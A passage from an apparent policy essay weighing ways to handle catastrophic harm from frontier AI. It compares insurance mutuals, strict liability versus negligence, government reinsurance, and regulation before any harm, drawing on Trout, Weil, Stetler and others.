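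A mutual addresses the main weakness of Friedman's scheme, because members would share the cost of monitoring instead of leaving it to each other. It could also borrow engineers from its members, who know more about frontier models than ordinary insurers do. Trout would bar developers from meeting the requirement through their own insurance companies, as Google and Microsoft might otherwise do. If the industry failed to organize a mutual, the government could force insurers to provide cover jointly, probably at higher prices.

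*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) cites the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. But an AI mutual would have less experience to learn from than one in a city with many houses and frequent fires, because it would have only a handful of members and, with luck, no catastrophes.

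The mutual's effect also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the mutual could save money by keeping industry standards low, because courts often judge a developer's conduct partly by what others in the industry do. If one member adopted a better safety measure, the others might look careless for not using it. Trout therefore thinks strict liability would work better with a mutual, since members would have to pay for accidents even if the whole industry's standards were low.

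None of this provides enough money for the largest losses, even with catastrophe bonds. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and government-backed reinsurance for rare, extreme ones. The government reinsurance would improve a developer's incentives only if the developer paid a price that reflected its own risk.

### Rules before any harm

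In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. According to Weil's reply, they thought tort law evolved too slowly and couldn't deal adequately with very large harms. They also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation and that reckless developers would ignore the threat of lawsuits.

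Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff give a similar warning, based on cyber insurance. According to Trout, their work shows that insurers would find it hard to price each frontier developer's risk. Trout agrees, but thinks a government agency would struggle too, because the developers have almost all the relevant expertise.

A rule requiring precautions works regardless of what a developer could pay in damages, so even a badly chosen one can help. In the earlier worked example, under liability alone, a developer with $250 billion spends $0.9 billion on precautions instead of the ideal $5.1 billion, which leaves $64 billion of expected harm. A rule requiring $3 billion of equally useful precautions would be far too lenient, but would cut the remaining expected harm to $8 billion. A rule requiring $10 billion would be too strict, and would cost society about $4 billion more than the ideal rule.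 Either mistake would cost society much less than relying on liability alone.

The calculation assumes that regulators know which precautions work. Weil doubts this, since nobody yet knows how to make a system safe regardless of its capability. Regulators can require established practices but can't easily make companies discover new ones. Weil argues that strict liability gives developers a reason to keep looking for better precautions, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would see how a system failed. If liability discouraged AI projects with wide benefits, Weil would rather subsidize those projects than excuse developers from paying for harm.

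Weil is right that regulators must estimate the risk too, at least implicitly. But the cap also limits a developer's reward for discovering a better precaution. Punitive damages or fees would have to correct this before liability could do what Weil wants.

Weil also accepts that liability isn't enough on its own. Private companies may be unable to protect their models from foreign intelligence services, even if they would owe damages for a theft. Weil supports government help with security and possibly direct regulation of open-weight models.

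Anthropic's emphasis has changed since 2024, when it told California lawmakers in a letter that it preferred deterrence to enforcement before any harm occurred. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training.

New rules could also unintentionally weaken liability. Judges sometimes conclude that regulations replace the right to sue, so Weil told Filan that any AI safety law should explicitly preserve that right. Otherwise, a developer that met a weak standard might owe nothing for a $10 billion accident, even if it could easily pay.
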